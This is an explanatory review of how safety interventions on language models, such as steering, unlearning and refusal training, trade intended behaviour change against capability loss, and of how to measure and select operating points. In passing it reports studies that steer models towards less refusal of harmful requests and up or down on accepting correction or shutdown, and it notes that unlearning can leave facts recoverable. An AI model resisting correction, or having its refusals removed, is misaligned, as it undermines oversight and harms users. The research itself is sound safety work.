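# The trade-off between intervention strength and capability loss in AI safety techniques

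## What is gained and lost when a model's behaviour is changed

The trade-off between intervention strength and capability loss arises whenever someone alters a finished language model to make it safer. Developers may want a model to refuse dangerous requests, to lose its knowledge of how to build a weapon, or to stop agreeing with whatever its user believes. Techniques exist for all of these, and most have an adjustable strength. They can also damage abilities the developers meant to keep, such as arithmetic, general knowledge or fluent writing, and stronger interventions generally do more damage.

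### Weights, layers and activations

A language model computes which token, a word or piece of a word, is likely to follow a given text, and it writes by repeating this step. It does this with a neural network, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as many small processing units, or neurons, in successive layers. The weights are the numbers that set how strongly one neuron affects another. They store what the model has learnt and stay the same from one prompt to the next.

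Activations are the numbers that the network computes while it processes a particular text, so they differ with every prompt. At each layer, every token has its own vector, a list of a few thousand activations. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, explains, each layer takes this vector as input, computes something and adds the result back. The vector at any depth is the sum of the input and the outputs of all earlier layers. Anyone with access to the network can add another vector, and all later layers will process the altered sum.

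In pre-training, developers run the model over billions or trillions of examples and adjust its weights to reduce its errors. Fine-tuning continues the adjustment on a smaller, chosen dataset. It can use examples of the desired output or reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own outputs and shifts the weights towards the kind that scored well. Training lowers the loss, a measure of how far the outputs are from the desired ones. Developers often combine several losses, multiplying each by a loss weight that sets how much it counts.

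### Five techniques

Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, sort the ways of adapting a model by what they alter: fine-tuning alters the weights, prompting alters the input, and steering alters the activations during use. Five families of technique matter for the trade-off:

- Activation steering adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model is running, and the coefficient that multiplies the vector sets the strength.
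- Unlearning changes the weights so that the model loses what it learnt from one body of data, the forget set, but keeps its performance on another, the retain set; the number of training steps and the loss weights of the two sets determine the strength.
- Refusal training fine-tunes the weights on requests that the model should decline, and its strength depends on the number of training steps and on the share of refusals among the examples.
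- Ablation sets the contribution of a neuron, a weight or a whole circuit (a group of connected parts that together produce a behaviour) to zero or to a neutral value, and the share of the network that it removes is its strength.
- Representation engineering, as a form of training, adjusts the weights until the activations follow a prescribed pattern, and the loss weight on that pattern sets the strength.

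Steering replaces the activation vector h at some layer with h′ = h + αv, where v is the steering vector and α is the coefficient. A negative α pushes the behaviour in the opposite direction. In a common version of unlearning, training raises the average loss on the forget set while lowering the average loss on the retain set. *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) takes this version as its starting point.

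The names overlap in the literature. Barez and colleagues use "representation engineering" for changes to activations that leave the weights alone, which makes steering a part of it. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) also includes changes to weights. Since steering already has its own name, the longer term is most useful for methods that train the weights. Ablation can be done either way. A researcher can suppress a component each time the model runs, or edit the weights once so that the component never contributes again. An operator can switch steering off at any moment, whereas fine-tuning is hard to undo, so a badly chosen strength is a more serious mistake when it is in the weights.

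### Operating points and the Pareto frontier

The target effect is the measured change in the behaviour or knowledge that the intervention is meant to alter. Collateral damage is any loss in abilities or behaviours that the intervention is meant to leave alone. Ostermann and colleagues call a technique "specific" if it causes little collateral damage. An operating point is one intervention at one fixed strength, together with its measured target effect and collateral damage.

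One operating point dominates another if its target effect is no smaller, its damage is no larger, and it is strictly better on at least one of these measures. The Pareto frontier consists of the tested operating points that no other tested point dominates.

Suppose a developer wants a model to stop abandoning correct answers when a user objects to them. The target effect is the fall in the share of conversations in which this happens. Collateral damage is the fall in accuracy on a general-knowledge test. The developer tries steering at three coefficients and fine-tuning at two lengths, with these fictitious results in percentage points:

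| Operating point | Technique and strength | Target effect | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Steering, coefficient 1 | 10 | 0.5 |
| B | Steering, coefficient 2 | 24 | 2 |
| C | Steering, coefficient 4 | 27 | 9 |
| D | Fine-tuning, 200 steps | 18 | 3 |
| E | Fine-tuning, 1,000 steps | 35 | 6 |

B dominates D because it has a larger target effect (24 points compared with 18) and loses less accuracy (2 points compared with 3). E dominates C in the same way. Nothing in the table dominates A, B or E, so those three points make up the frontier. On a graph with damage on the horizontal axis and target effect on the vertical axis, the frontier rises steeply from A to B and then flattens towards E, while C and D lie below it and to the right. The unchanged model is at the origin. The developer has not tested the strengths between the three frontier points, so a line drawn through them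 only suggests what the results there might be.

Which options are on the frontier depends on what else the developer tried. C would be on it without the fine-tuning runs, because neither A nor B reaches 27 points. One more trial could also remove B from the frontier.

None of A, B and E dominates another, so choosing among them requires a value judgement. One way to make it is to decide how much target effect would justify losing a point of accuracy. Moving from A to B gains 14 points of target effect and loses 1.5 points of accuracy, or about 9 gained for each point lost. Moving from B to E gains 11 and loses 4, or fewer than 3 for each point lost. A developer who would give up a point of accuracy for 2 points of target effect should therefore choose E, one who requires 5 should choose B, and one who requires 12 should choose A. The required ratio will differ between a medical service and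 a chat companion. The developer can instead make the judgement by setting a capability budget, the largest loss they will accept on chosen benchmarks (standard tests), and taking the largest target effect within it, as Raj (2026) does for steering in *How Far Can You Steer?* A budget of 1 point leads to A, 3 points to B and 6 points to E.

Changing a technique's strength moves it along a curve that trades its intended effect against capability loss, whereas a better technique achieves the same effect with less loss. Liu and colleagues draw this distinction for unlearning, where stronger forgetting tends to reduce retention whatever the training method. They focus on improving the data instead. A better search for the examples to forget and to retain can produce more forgetting for the same loss of retention, which shifts the curve outward.

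### Where the damage comes from

Sometimes the ability being targeted and another ability depend on the same parts of the model. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so silencing a neuron to remove one concept disturbs the others. A widely held explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model encodes more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts must overlap. Barez and colleagues caution that this remains a hypothesis for large language models, since neurons with several meanings can arise even when there are enough dimensions for every concept.

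Steering experiments offer some evidence that different behaviours and abilities share parts of a model's internal workings. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates activations within a plane instead of adding a vector to them. Benchmark accuracy mostly held up through the full rotation, but one small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, did worse between 160 and 280 degrees. The paper attributes this to interference between features in the plane, which fits the drop but was not tested separately. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence. Weak steering sometimes improved abilities it did not target, and reversing the direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss. A random disturbance should do about the same harm in either direction, so the steered concept and the ability seem to be connected inside the model.

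Other damage occurs because the change is larger than the target requires. Ordinary steering adds its vector at every token. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) examines adding it at only a fraction of them. When Gemma 2-2B was steered towards less toxic text, repetition and perplexity rose steadily with the share of tokens steered. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a language model and is a rough sign of lost fluency. Steering fewer tokens could generally recover the behaviour with less loss of fluency. The benefit was partial, because the best coefficient tended to rise as the share of tokens fell.

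Barez and colleagues report that ROME and MEMIT, two early methods for editing single facts in a model's weights, substantially harmed general capabilities. They also report that the later methods AlphaEdit and CrispEdit greatly reduced this harm and edited more effectively, which suggests that much of the earlier damage was avoidable.

At high strengths a model may stop producing coherent text. *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* (2026) describes steering CodeGemma-7B towards one of two plotting libraries when it writes programs. As the steering coefficient rose from 1 to 4.5, control over the library kept increasing, but past a moderate range the programs became repetitive or broke off unfinished. This may be because strong steering pushes activations outside their natural range, as *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*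 (2026) suggests. Later layers would then receive inputs unlike any from training.

Multiple-choice tests can miss this kind of failure because the model only has to answer with a single letter. Raj chose steering strengths that kept the estimated loss on three multiple-choice benchmarks within 3 points, then had the models write freely. In 12 of 288 sets of answers, at least one answer had not ended after 4,096 tokens. All 12 sets came from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

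Incoherence also distorts measurements of the target effect. A model that writes gibberish produces no dangerous instructions or flattery, so the intervention will appear to have worked if the test counts only those outputs.

If an intervention changed the model's behaviour too much or made its text incoherent, a weaker or narrower intervention should help. But if the targeted ability and the damaged one share internal mechanisms, a weaker intervention reduces both the damage and the intended effect. A better trade-off then probably requires a different direction or set of components.

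### Why a single strength cannot rank two techniques

In the fictitious example, a developer who compared steering at coefficient 2 (B) with fine-tuning for 200 steps (D) would find steering better on both measures. A developer who compared steering at coefficient 4 (C) with fine-tuning for 1,000 steps (E) would find fine-tuning better on both. Each comparison is correct at the strengths tested, but neither supports a general ranking, because steering does better when the developer wants little damage and fine-tuning does better when the developer wants a large change.

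Matching the strengths does not solve the problem, because a coefficient and a number of training steps have no common unit. Even two coefficients are hard to compare. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) measures the size of an intervention as ρ = ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖, the length of the change to the activation divided by the activation's original length. The same coefficient produced very different values of ρ across layers and models.

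Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods and, for each adjustable one, plotted a curve of damage against the target effect. Damage generally rose with the effect, so a technique reported at only one strength can look harmless or powerful depending on the strength chosen. The ranking of the methods also changed with the kind of damage measured, so even full curves rank techniques only on the abilities tested.

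Measuring or judging such a curve raises three questions. The first is which tests should represent the target effect and the damage, and at which strengths to run them. The second is which techniques give more of the intended change for the same loss. The third is whether a good trade-off predicts robustness, meaning how far the intended change and the behaviours it should have left unchanged persist under new inputs, hostile prompts or changes to the weights. The third question is separate because a frontier describes a model only under the conditions of the test, and knowledge that unlearning appears to have removed can come back.

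## Choosing what to measure

Two tests of the same model can give very different values for the target effect or collateral damage, so the choice of tests partly determines which operating points are on the frontier.

### The target effect

Researchers usually measure the target effect by the probability the model assigns to a prepared answer, a judge's ratings of the model's open-ended responses, or the model's accuracy on questions about knowledge it should have lost.

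A probability test pairs each question with two prepared answers, only one of which shows the behaviour. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whatever the merits of their opinion, one answer agrees with the user and the other does not. The network computes a score called a logit for each possible next token, and a higher logit makes that token more likely. Raj converts the logits of the two answers, z⁺ for the one that shows the behaviour and z⁻ for the other, into a probability:

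π = exp(z⁺) / (exp(z⁺) + exp(z⁻))

The target effect is the change in average π across the questions. This measure takes little compute and detects shifts too small to change the model's choice, but it excludes the probabilities of all other tokens. If an intervention lowered the probabilities of the two answers from 40% each to 2% and 1%, π would rise from 0.5 to 0.67, even though the model would almost never give either answer.

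*Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) argues that multiple-choice tests are unrepresentative of deployment, where a behaviour has to persist through a whole response. Most evaluations of steering still rely on them, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026).

Raj's results show how much multiple-choice and free-text tests can disagree. After choosing steering strengths by multiple choice, Raj had a language model rate free-text answers from 0 to 4 for how strongly they showed the behaviour. Averaged over four models, sycophancy changed as intended, from 2.29 without steering to 1.35 with downward steering and 2.77 with upward steering. Refusal fell from 2.62 to 2.25 with downward steering, but it also fell slightly, to 2.51, with upward steering. Hallucination, the presentation of invented information as fact, rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 with steering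 in either direction. The smaller differences are uncertain because there were only 24 prompts per behaviour. Even so, a developer who wants fewer hallucinations should not rely on multiple choice alone. The developer can use it to search many strengths, then check the few that look best with free text.

For unlearning, the obvious measure is accuracy on questions about the forget set. On a four-option test, accuracy should fall to about 25%, the score expected from random guessing. A much lower score suggests that the model still contains the information needed to identify the right answer and uses it to choose a wrong one.

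### Fluency and general ability

A safety intervention can cause collateral damage in four areas: fluency, general ability, control properties and other safety behaviours. A model can do well in one area and badly in another.

Measures of the target effect often miss lost fluency. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used an unlearning algorithm called JensUn to remove four topics from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The share of facts that the model could still reveal fell from 95% to 14%, but 77% of its answers to questions on those topics were gibberish.

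Perplexity, the usual measure of fluency, is the exponential of the average of −log p, where p is the probability a model assigns to each actual next token. Researchers calculate it in two ways. Raj measured the steered models' perplexity on fixed passages from Wikipedia, which tests whether they still predict ordinary text but doesn't require them to write. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) used the unaltered model to calculate the perplexity of the altered model's output. This does test writing, but repetitive text can score well because repeated words are easy to predict, so it helps to read some of the outputs or have a judge rate them.

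Fluent text can still be wrong. Hu and colleagues removed facts about famous people from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and asked it about unrelated subjects. With one algorithm, the perplexity of its answers was 2.1, slightly better than the original model's 2.3. Yet the answers shared little wording with the original model's, with an average ROUGE-L recall of only 0.19. This measure is the length of the longest sequence of words that both answers contain in the same order, divided by the length of the original answer. Some answers may have been correct but worded differently, so the score probably overstates the loss.

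Tests of general ability should cover knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, because one can decline without the others. Raj's protected suite, the benchmarks on which a developer explicitly limits the loss, consisted of three multiple-choice tests covering knowledge, science and common sense. At the intervention strengths that met the 3-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by an average of 10.2 points. Raj used only 64 GSM8K problems, and the fall was statistically clear in 14 of 56 conditions, so the average is more reliable than any single result.

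One likely reason for the gap is that GSM8K requires a written solution. In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, Wang and Bagci (2026) damaged eight models by compressing or randomly perturbing them, then asked the same questions in several answer formats. Ability declined about 1.45 times as fast when a model had to write a short answer as when it had to choose one, even when formatting mistakes were ignored. Safety interventions may cause a different pattern of damage, but a protected suite should include at least one test that requires written answers.

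### Control properties

A control property is a behaviour close to the target that must not change. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, give two examples. When the aim is to reduce over-refusal (refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones), the model must still refuse harmful requests. When the aim is to make a model follow a supplied document that contradicts its memory, it must still answer correctly from memory when there is no document.

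Goyal and Daumé measure refusal of harmful requests by the share of responses without a refusal phrase and by the harmfulness that a classifier, Llama Guard 2, assigns to the responses. These measures can disagree because gibberish contains no refusal phrase but is not harmful. Of the 12 earlier steering methods and benchmarks they reviewed, eight included tests of fluency or general benchmarks, but only one included a full test of a control property and one a partial test. In their own experiments, steering against over-refusal largely preserved refusal of ordinary harmful requests, but jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards) require a separate test.

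For unlearning, the control property is knowledge of closely related facts, and a general benchmark can completely miss the loss of that knowledge. Peleg and colleagues used an algorithm called GradDiff to remove the four topics from Ministral-3-3B. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, went from 65.3% to 65.6%, but accuracy on other facts about the same people and things fell from 38.7% to 12.0%.

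### Other safety behaviours

An intervention can also change safety behaviours that are not closely related to its target. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) tested for such changes using five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Each intervention had one of five goals: less refusal of harmful requests, less explicit bias, less implicit bias, fewer contradictions of a supplied text, or fewer unsupported claims. The study then tested the steered models on 18 datasets covering nine areas: the five targets, reasoning, honesty, moral and political judgement, and social behaviours such as sycophancy.

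They summarise the side effects as entanglement:

Entanglement = √[(1/n) Σ (y′ − y)²]

Here y and y′ are the scores on a dataset before and after steering, and the sum covers the n datasets outside the target area. Entanglement with reasoning stayed below 2 percentage points for every goal. Social behaviours and moral and political judgement changed much more, by over 10 points on Llama and about 5 on the other models. A developer who tested only reasoning would have missed most of the damage. Part of the difference may come from GPQA, a set of expert-level questions. Models this small tend to score close to guessing on it, so their scores have little room to fall.

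Some individual changes were far larger. Social behaviours worsened by as much as 76%, and suppressing refusal reduced agreement with common moral judgements by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination moved political answers up to 25% to the right in one model and up to 28% to the left in another. The side effects depended on the combination of method, model and goal, so developers have to test the combination they plan to use.

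In their refusal experiments, Siu and colleagues steered models only towards less refusal, which made them less safe, because earlier work had found that steering towards more refusal makes models refuse everything. Their results therefore give little guidance on the side effects of strengthening refusal.

Siu and colleagues normally rejected any steering setting that changed the model's next-token probabilities on harmless instructions by more than a fixed amount. Without this filter, steering had a larger effect on refusal and hallucination when those were the targets, but entanglement often more than doubled. The filter takes little compute and can screen out bad settings before the full set of tests is run.

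Entanglement is an imperfect measure of damage because squaring removes the sign, so an improvement raises it as much as an equal loss. Readers also need the signed change on each dataset, both for entanglement and for any composite score that merges several layers.

An aggregate score can mislead even when it covers only the target behaviour. Raedler, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, steered models away from social stereotypes. In models that had only been pre-trained, steering suppressed stereotyped outputs, as intended. In fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, and the aggregate bias measures did not reveal the difference. In an invented example, a model gives 40 stereotyped, 40 counter-stereotyped and 20 unrelated answers before steering, and 42, 53 and 5 after. The stereotyped share of the relevant answers falls from 50% to 44%,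 so the bias score improves even though stereotyped answers have become more common. Reporting the count of each kind of answer would reveal this increase.

No fixed list of tests can cover every side effect. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a way to search for side effects that such a list misses. The method compares the outputs of the original and altered models on matched prompts, proposes differences and tests them statistically. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences it reports. Researchers can use the results to decide what to add to the fixed tests.

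### Why unlearning needs an asymmetric test

A test of forgetting should include many wordings of the question about each fact in the forget set and use the worst-case score, because one revealing answer is enough to show that a fact remains accessible. Retention covers everything else the model knows, which is far too much to list, so it should be measured as an average over a wide range of other facts, with extra attention to those most like the forget set.

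Peleg and colleagues built a benchmark called SUITE on this principle. For each of four topics, including the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster, it has 25 facts to forget and three kinds of question about each:

- A direct question names the topic, as in how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart.
- A reverse question supplies the fact and asks for the topic, as in which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff.
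- An indirect question leaves out the name and requires an extra step of reasoning, for example by referring to the disaster of January 1986.

Each question has 15 variants, and a fact counts as forgotten only if none of the model's answers reveals it. Reverse questions help distinguish forgetting from avoidance, because a model may have learnt only to withhold the answer when the topic's name appears.

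The retention questions cover 16 levels of similarity to the topic, from the shuttle's earlier flights to distant subjects. Some share only a sentence pattern with the forget questions (how many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished the 100 metres) or only a word (the depth of Challenger Deep, part of an ocean trench).

To see what earlier benchmarks miss, Peleg and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with six unlearning algorithms on older-style data, which contained only direct forget questions and topic-related retention questions. The table shows the percentage of Challenger facts each model still revealed and its accuracy on other facts about the shuttle.

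| Algorithm | Direct questions | Reverse questions | Any question | Other shuttle facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 100 | 100 | 44 |
| GradDiff | 0 | 8 | 16 | 0 |
| JensUn | 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| NPO | 16 | 92 | 96 | 16 |
| PDU | 12 | 92 | 92 | 12 |
| RMU | 4 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

All six algorithms appear to work when tested only with direct questions. Reverse questions show that NPO, PDU and RMU left nearly all the facts accessible, and every algorithm badly damaged knowledge of the shuttle itself. The older style of test also measured retention on the training questions, where NPO raised accuracy on related topics from 27.7% to 76.5%. Accuracy on new questions about the same topics fell from 36.0% to 20.8%.

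Better training data solved part of the problem. Using SUITE's training questions cut NPO's worst-case figure from 96% to 12%, but RMU's stayed at 100%. JensUn++ is Peleg and colleagues' own algorithm, so its lead on their benchmark needs to be confirmed on others.

Real questions can also mix the two kinds of knowledge. Hu and colleagues give the example of whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraine, since Botox is both a common medicine and a toxin that could be used as a weapon. Their benchmark, BLUR, approximates such cases by joining a forget question to an unrelated retention question. For instance, it asks a model trained to forget Harry Potter what Harry sees in a magic mirror, and then asks about a kingdom in another series of novels. On the Harry Potter and famous-people datasets, overlap with the original answer to the retention question was typically two to three times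 lower for joined questions than when the model received the retention question alone. Some of this drop may come from asking two questions at once. The study doesn't rule this out, because it reports no overlap score for the unaltered model on the joined questions.

BLUR's other test makes a cleaner comparison because it replaces one wrong option in an MMLU question with a term from the forget set, leaving the right answer unchanged. This swap lowered accuracy after unlearning with RMU from 61% to 50%, but it barely affected the algorithms that act on output probabilities. RMU, which changes a model's internal activations, seems to have tied the disruption to particular words.

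### Scores that mislead

Even a well-chosen test can mislead if its scoring doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. A common example is a correct answer in the wrong format. When Wang and Bagci required models to write each answer twice inside a template, 83% of the errors at intermediate damage broke the template, and 79% of those still contained the right answer. A broken format matters if other software has to read the output, but it is different from missing knowledge. Scoring the answers both strictly and leniently on format separates the two.

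Changing the answer format can reverse a result. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), all 12 fine-tuned versions of a model appeared to have lost common-sense ability, by 3.0 points. When the models answered the same 300 questions with only a letter, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points. But on logic questions, letter-only answers lowered the base model's score to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing. It is therefore sensible to check first that the unaltered model performs normally in the chosen format.

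Some responses contain no final answer, so counting correct, wrong and missing answers separately would show whether an intervention made a model less accurate or stopped it from finishing. *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026) counts missing answers before marking the rest. A Qwen model gave no usable answer in 52 of 450 attempts at mathematics problems, but always answered on a science test. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) attributes most answer-extraction failures on a mathematics benchmark to missing final answers rather than faulty extraction software.

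Benchmarks on which the model already scores near the maximum make both the target effect and collateral damage harder to measure. They leave little room for improvement on the target effect. Siu and colleagues adjust for this by dividing the gain by the remaining gap, (y′ − y) / (1 − y), so a rise from 90% to 95% closes half the gap, while a rise from 40% to 45% closes a twelfth. Easy benchmarks can also hide collateral damage, because scores can stay near the maximum while the model becomes less confident in its answers. Wang and Bagci found that tasks failed later if the intact model gave the right answer a much higher probability than the most probable wrong one. Harder questions should therefore reveal damage sooner, unless they are so hard that the model was already guessing.

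Language-model judges make mistakes too. If a judge is equally lenient towards all outputs, the error largely cancels when a researcher subtracts the unaltered model's score. But an error that grows with intervention strength distorts the frontier, for instance if the judge mistakes incoherent text for caution. Raj hid the steering condition from the judge but did not compare its ratings with human ones. People can check a sample of ratings from each strength. It also helps to have a measure that needs no judge, so *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) repeats its comparison of steering methods using the logits of true and false answers.

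Refusals are easy to mistake for ignorance. On a knowledge benchmark, a model that declines a harmless biology question gets the same mark as one that does not know the answer, so over-refusal looks like lost knowledge. On an unlearning benchmark, the same confusion makes the intervention look better than it is. SUITE counts a refusal as forgetting if the answer does not reveal the fact, and JensUn++ trains the model to refuse, so its low scores do not show that the facts were removed from the weights. Hu and colleagues note that the ideal response after unlearning is also unsettled. A model that had never seen the data might invent an answer, while a stock reply of "I don't know" could reveal the unlearning. Reporting refusals separately, and checking whether the model still gives the right option a high probability, makes it easier to distinguish refusal from lost knowledge.

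## Sweeping the strength and fixing an operating point

A developer who tries many strengths and reports the best result on the same questions will usually overstate how well the intervention works. The strength with the best score may have suited those particular questions, and one that appears to stay within a capability budget may have done so by luck. Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022) warn in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* that a setting chosen to meet several limits on one dataset can exceed them on new data. The remedy is to choose the strength on one set of questions and measure its effects on another.

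### From steering vector to frozen operating point

Raj followed this principle with four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The study covered seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal, hallucination and willingness to accept correction or shutdown. It steered each behaviour both up and down, which gives 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction. The procedure has six steps:

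1. Split the data. Sycophancy had 900 examples for building the vector, 300 for validation and 300 for the final test. Each protected benchmark had one set of questions for selection and another for the final test, with between 1,172 and 1,500 questions in each.
2. Build a steering vector at every layer from the first set of examples.
3. Choose the layer with the validation examples, looking only at the target effect.
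4. At that layer, sweep nine coefficients from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5, and measure the target effect and the accuracy on the protected suite at each.
5. Discard every coefficient whose loss might exceed the budget, and take the largest target effect among the rest.
6. Freeze the layer and the coefficient, then test them on the held-out data. A failure at this stage does not lead to a new choice.

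The vectors came from contrastive activation addition, a standard steering method that uses the same kind of paired answers as a probability test. If h⁺ is the activation at the answer that shows the behaviour and h⁻ the activation at the other, the vector is the average difference over N examples:

v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

Whatever the two answers share, such as the topic, largely cancels out.

To choose the layer, Raj first steered at every layer with coefficients of −1 and 1, then tried all nine coefficients at the nine layers around the best one, and chose the layer with the largest sum of the best upward and best downward effects. This layer was 35% to 52% of the way through the network in Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, but 63% to 70% in Qwen2.5, so a developer should not copy the layer from another model. Raj did not consider capability when choosing the layer, so a different one might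 have given a slightly smaller effect with much less damage. Raj's frontiers, which were measured only at the chosen layer, may therefore understate the best trade-off the method can achieve.

The same steps work for techniques that train the weights. A developer can save the model at intervals during training and treat each saved version as one strength. Two training runs with the same settings can produce different results, so repeating at least the chosen run is worthwhile.

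### Expressing the strength as a relative dose

Because the size of the change that a coefficient produces varies between layers and models, Raj also reports the relative dose:

η = ‖αv‖ / r

Here r is the average length of the unsteered activations at the chosen layer. Raj rescaled all the vectors at a layer to a common length m, so η = |α|m / r. With m = 6 and r = 40, a coefficient of −1 gives a relative dose of 0.15, so the added vector is 15% as long as a typical activation.

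*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) shows how raw coefficients can produce a false finding. The researchers steered Qwen3 models of different sizes towards concepts such as Paris. The same raw coefficient added a vector whose length was 12% to 27% of the activations' length, depending on the model, with no clear relation to model size. In these units, larger models appeared easier to steer. The trend disappeared when they corrected any one of three things: the units, the measure of the effect, or the use of one fixed layer and strength for every model. Their best estimate is still that steerability rises slightly with size, but the confidence interval for that rise includes zero.

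*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) builds the dose into the intervention by scaling the vector to each token's own activation:

h′ = h + α‖h‖v̂

where v̂ is the steering vector rescaled to length 1. The coefficient is then itself the relative dose, and the paper sweeps it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Under Raj's definition, tokens with unusually short activations receive a larger dose than the average suggests. Methods that rotate activations have no equivalent coefficient, so the paper sweeps their angle instead.

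### Applying the capability budget

Let ΔA_k(α) be the change in accuracy on benchmark k at coefficient α, and let L_k(α) be the lower end of its 95% confidence interval. A coefficient is feasible under a budget ε if

C(α) = min_k L_k(α) ≥ −ε

The minimum picks out the worst of the protected benchmarks, so a gain on one cannot offset a loss on another. Raj's protected suite was MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (common sense). The confidence intervals came from a paired bootstrap, which resamples the questions with replacement 10,000 times, keeping the steered and unsteered answers to each question together, and recalculates the change each time.

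Using the lower bound requires the developer to show that the loss is small. Showing only that the loss is not statistically significant would be much easier, because a small test rarely finds a significant loss.

Suppose a developer wants to reduce sycophancy and gets these invented results, in percentage points. Each benchmark column gives the measured change, with its lower bound in brackets.

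| Coefficient | Target effect | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | Worst lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 4 | +0.1 (−0.7) | 0.0 (−0.9) | −0.2 (−0.9) | −0.9 |
| −1 | 9 | −0.3 (−1.5) | −0.5 (−1.8) | −0.9 (−2.1) | −2.1 |
| −1.5 | 13 | −1.2 (−2.7) | −0.9 (−2.5) | −1.9 (−3.4) | −3.4 |
| −2 | 15 | −2.6 (−4.4) | −1.8 (−3.7) | −3.1 (−4.9) | −4.9 |

With a budget of 3 points, the feasible coefficients are 0, −0.5 and −1, and the developer chooses −1 because it has the largest target effect. The developer must reject −1.5, even though its largest measured loss is 1.9 points, because the data are compatible with a loss of 3.4 points. With a budget of 1 point, the developer would choose −0.5, and with a budget of 5 points, −2.

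The developer then runs the held-out tests at −1. If the target effect is clearly above zero but the lower bound on HellaSwag is −3.2, the operating point has failed. Switching to −0.5 and testing it on the same held-out questions would turn those questions into selection data.

Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues offer a way to plan for such failures. The developer finds the frontier on one part of the data and ranks its settings from most to least likely to meet the limits. The developer then tests them in that order on the other part and stops at the first failure. Fixing the order in advance bounds the probability of approving any setting that breaks the limits, however long the list is. For steering, this would usually mean starting with a weak coefficient and working upwards, then using the strongest one that passed.

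*FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also chooses one strength on separate data and freezes it, but bases the choice on the target effect alone and checks capability afterwards. A method can therefore fail even if it would have passed at a lower strength, so the result reveals less about the frontier. The paper's rule for near-ties is useful with any procedure. It prefers a strength whose neighbours also do well over an isolated peak, which may be noise.

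### How well the choices held up

The target effects that Raj measured on validation data were almost unchanged on the test data. The 56 combinations and three budgets produced 109 distinct operating points with a nonzero coefficient. Across these points, the rank correlation between validation and test effects was 0.945, and the average effect was 12.5 points on validation and 12.4 on test. This agreement shows that the selection did not overfit, but not that the effects extend to other kinds of prompt, because both sets came from the same collections of multiple-choice questions.

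The capability results were less stable, especially under the smallest budget:

| Capability budget | Combinations left unsteered | Combinations steered | Passed both held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 32 | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 1 | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 0 | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

To pass, an operating point needed a target effect whose lower confidence bound was above zero, and it had to meet the budget again on new questions from all three benchmarks. Under the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 operating points kept their target effect, so nearly all the failures came from exceeding the capability budget. The percentages leave out the combinations for which the procedure chose no steering. When those are included, the 1-point budget gave a confirmed intervention in 9 of 56 cases, compared with 40 of 56 for the 3-point budget. Some of the 32 unsteered combinations might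 have had a usable coefficient below 0.5, the smallest that Raj tried.

Raising the capability-loss budget from 3 to 5 points added only three confirmed interventions. Under the 3-point budget, 12 of 14 operating points passed for Qwen2.5 but only 8 of 14 for Mistral. MMLU was often the limiting benchmark for Llama 3.1 and HellaSwag for the other models, so a suite with only one of these benchmarks would have allowed stronger steering in some models.

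### Why a 1-point budget is hard to confirm

Raj cautions that the low pass rate at 1 point may partly reflect wide confidence intervals instead of real damage. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, provide the statistics to see how large this problem can be. When two versions of a model answer the same N questions and neither is really better, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is

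√(p/N)

where p is the flip rate, the share of questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong.

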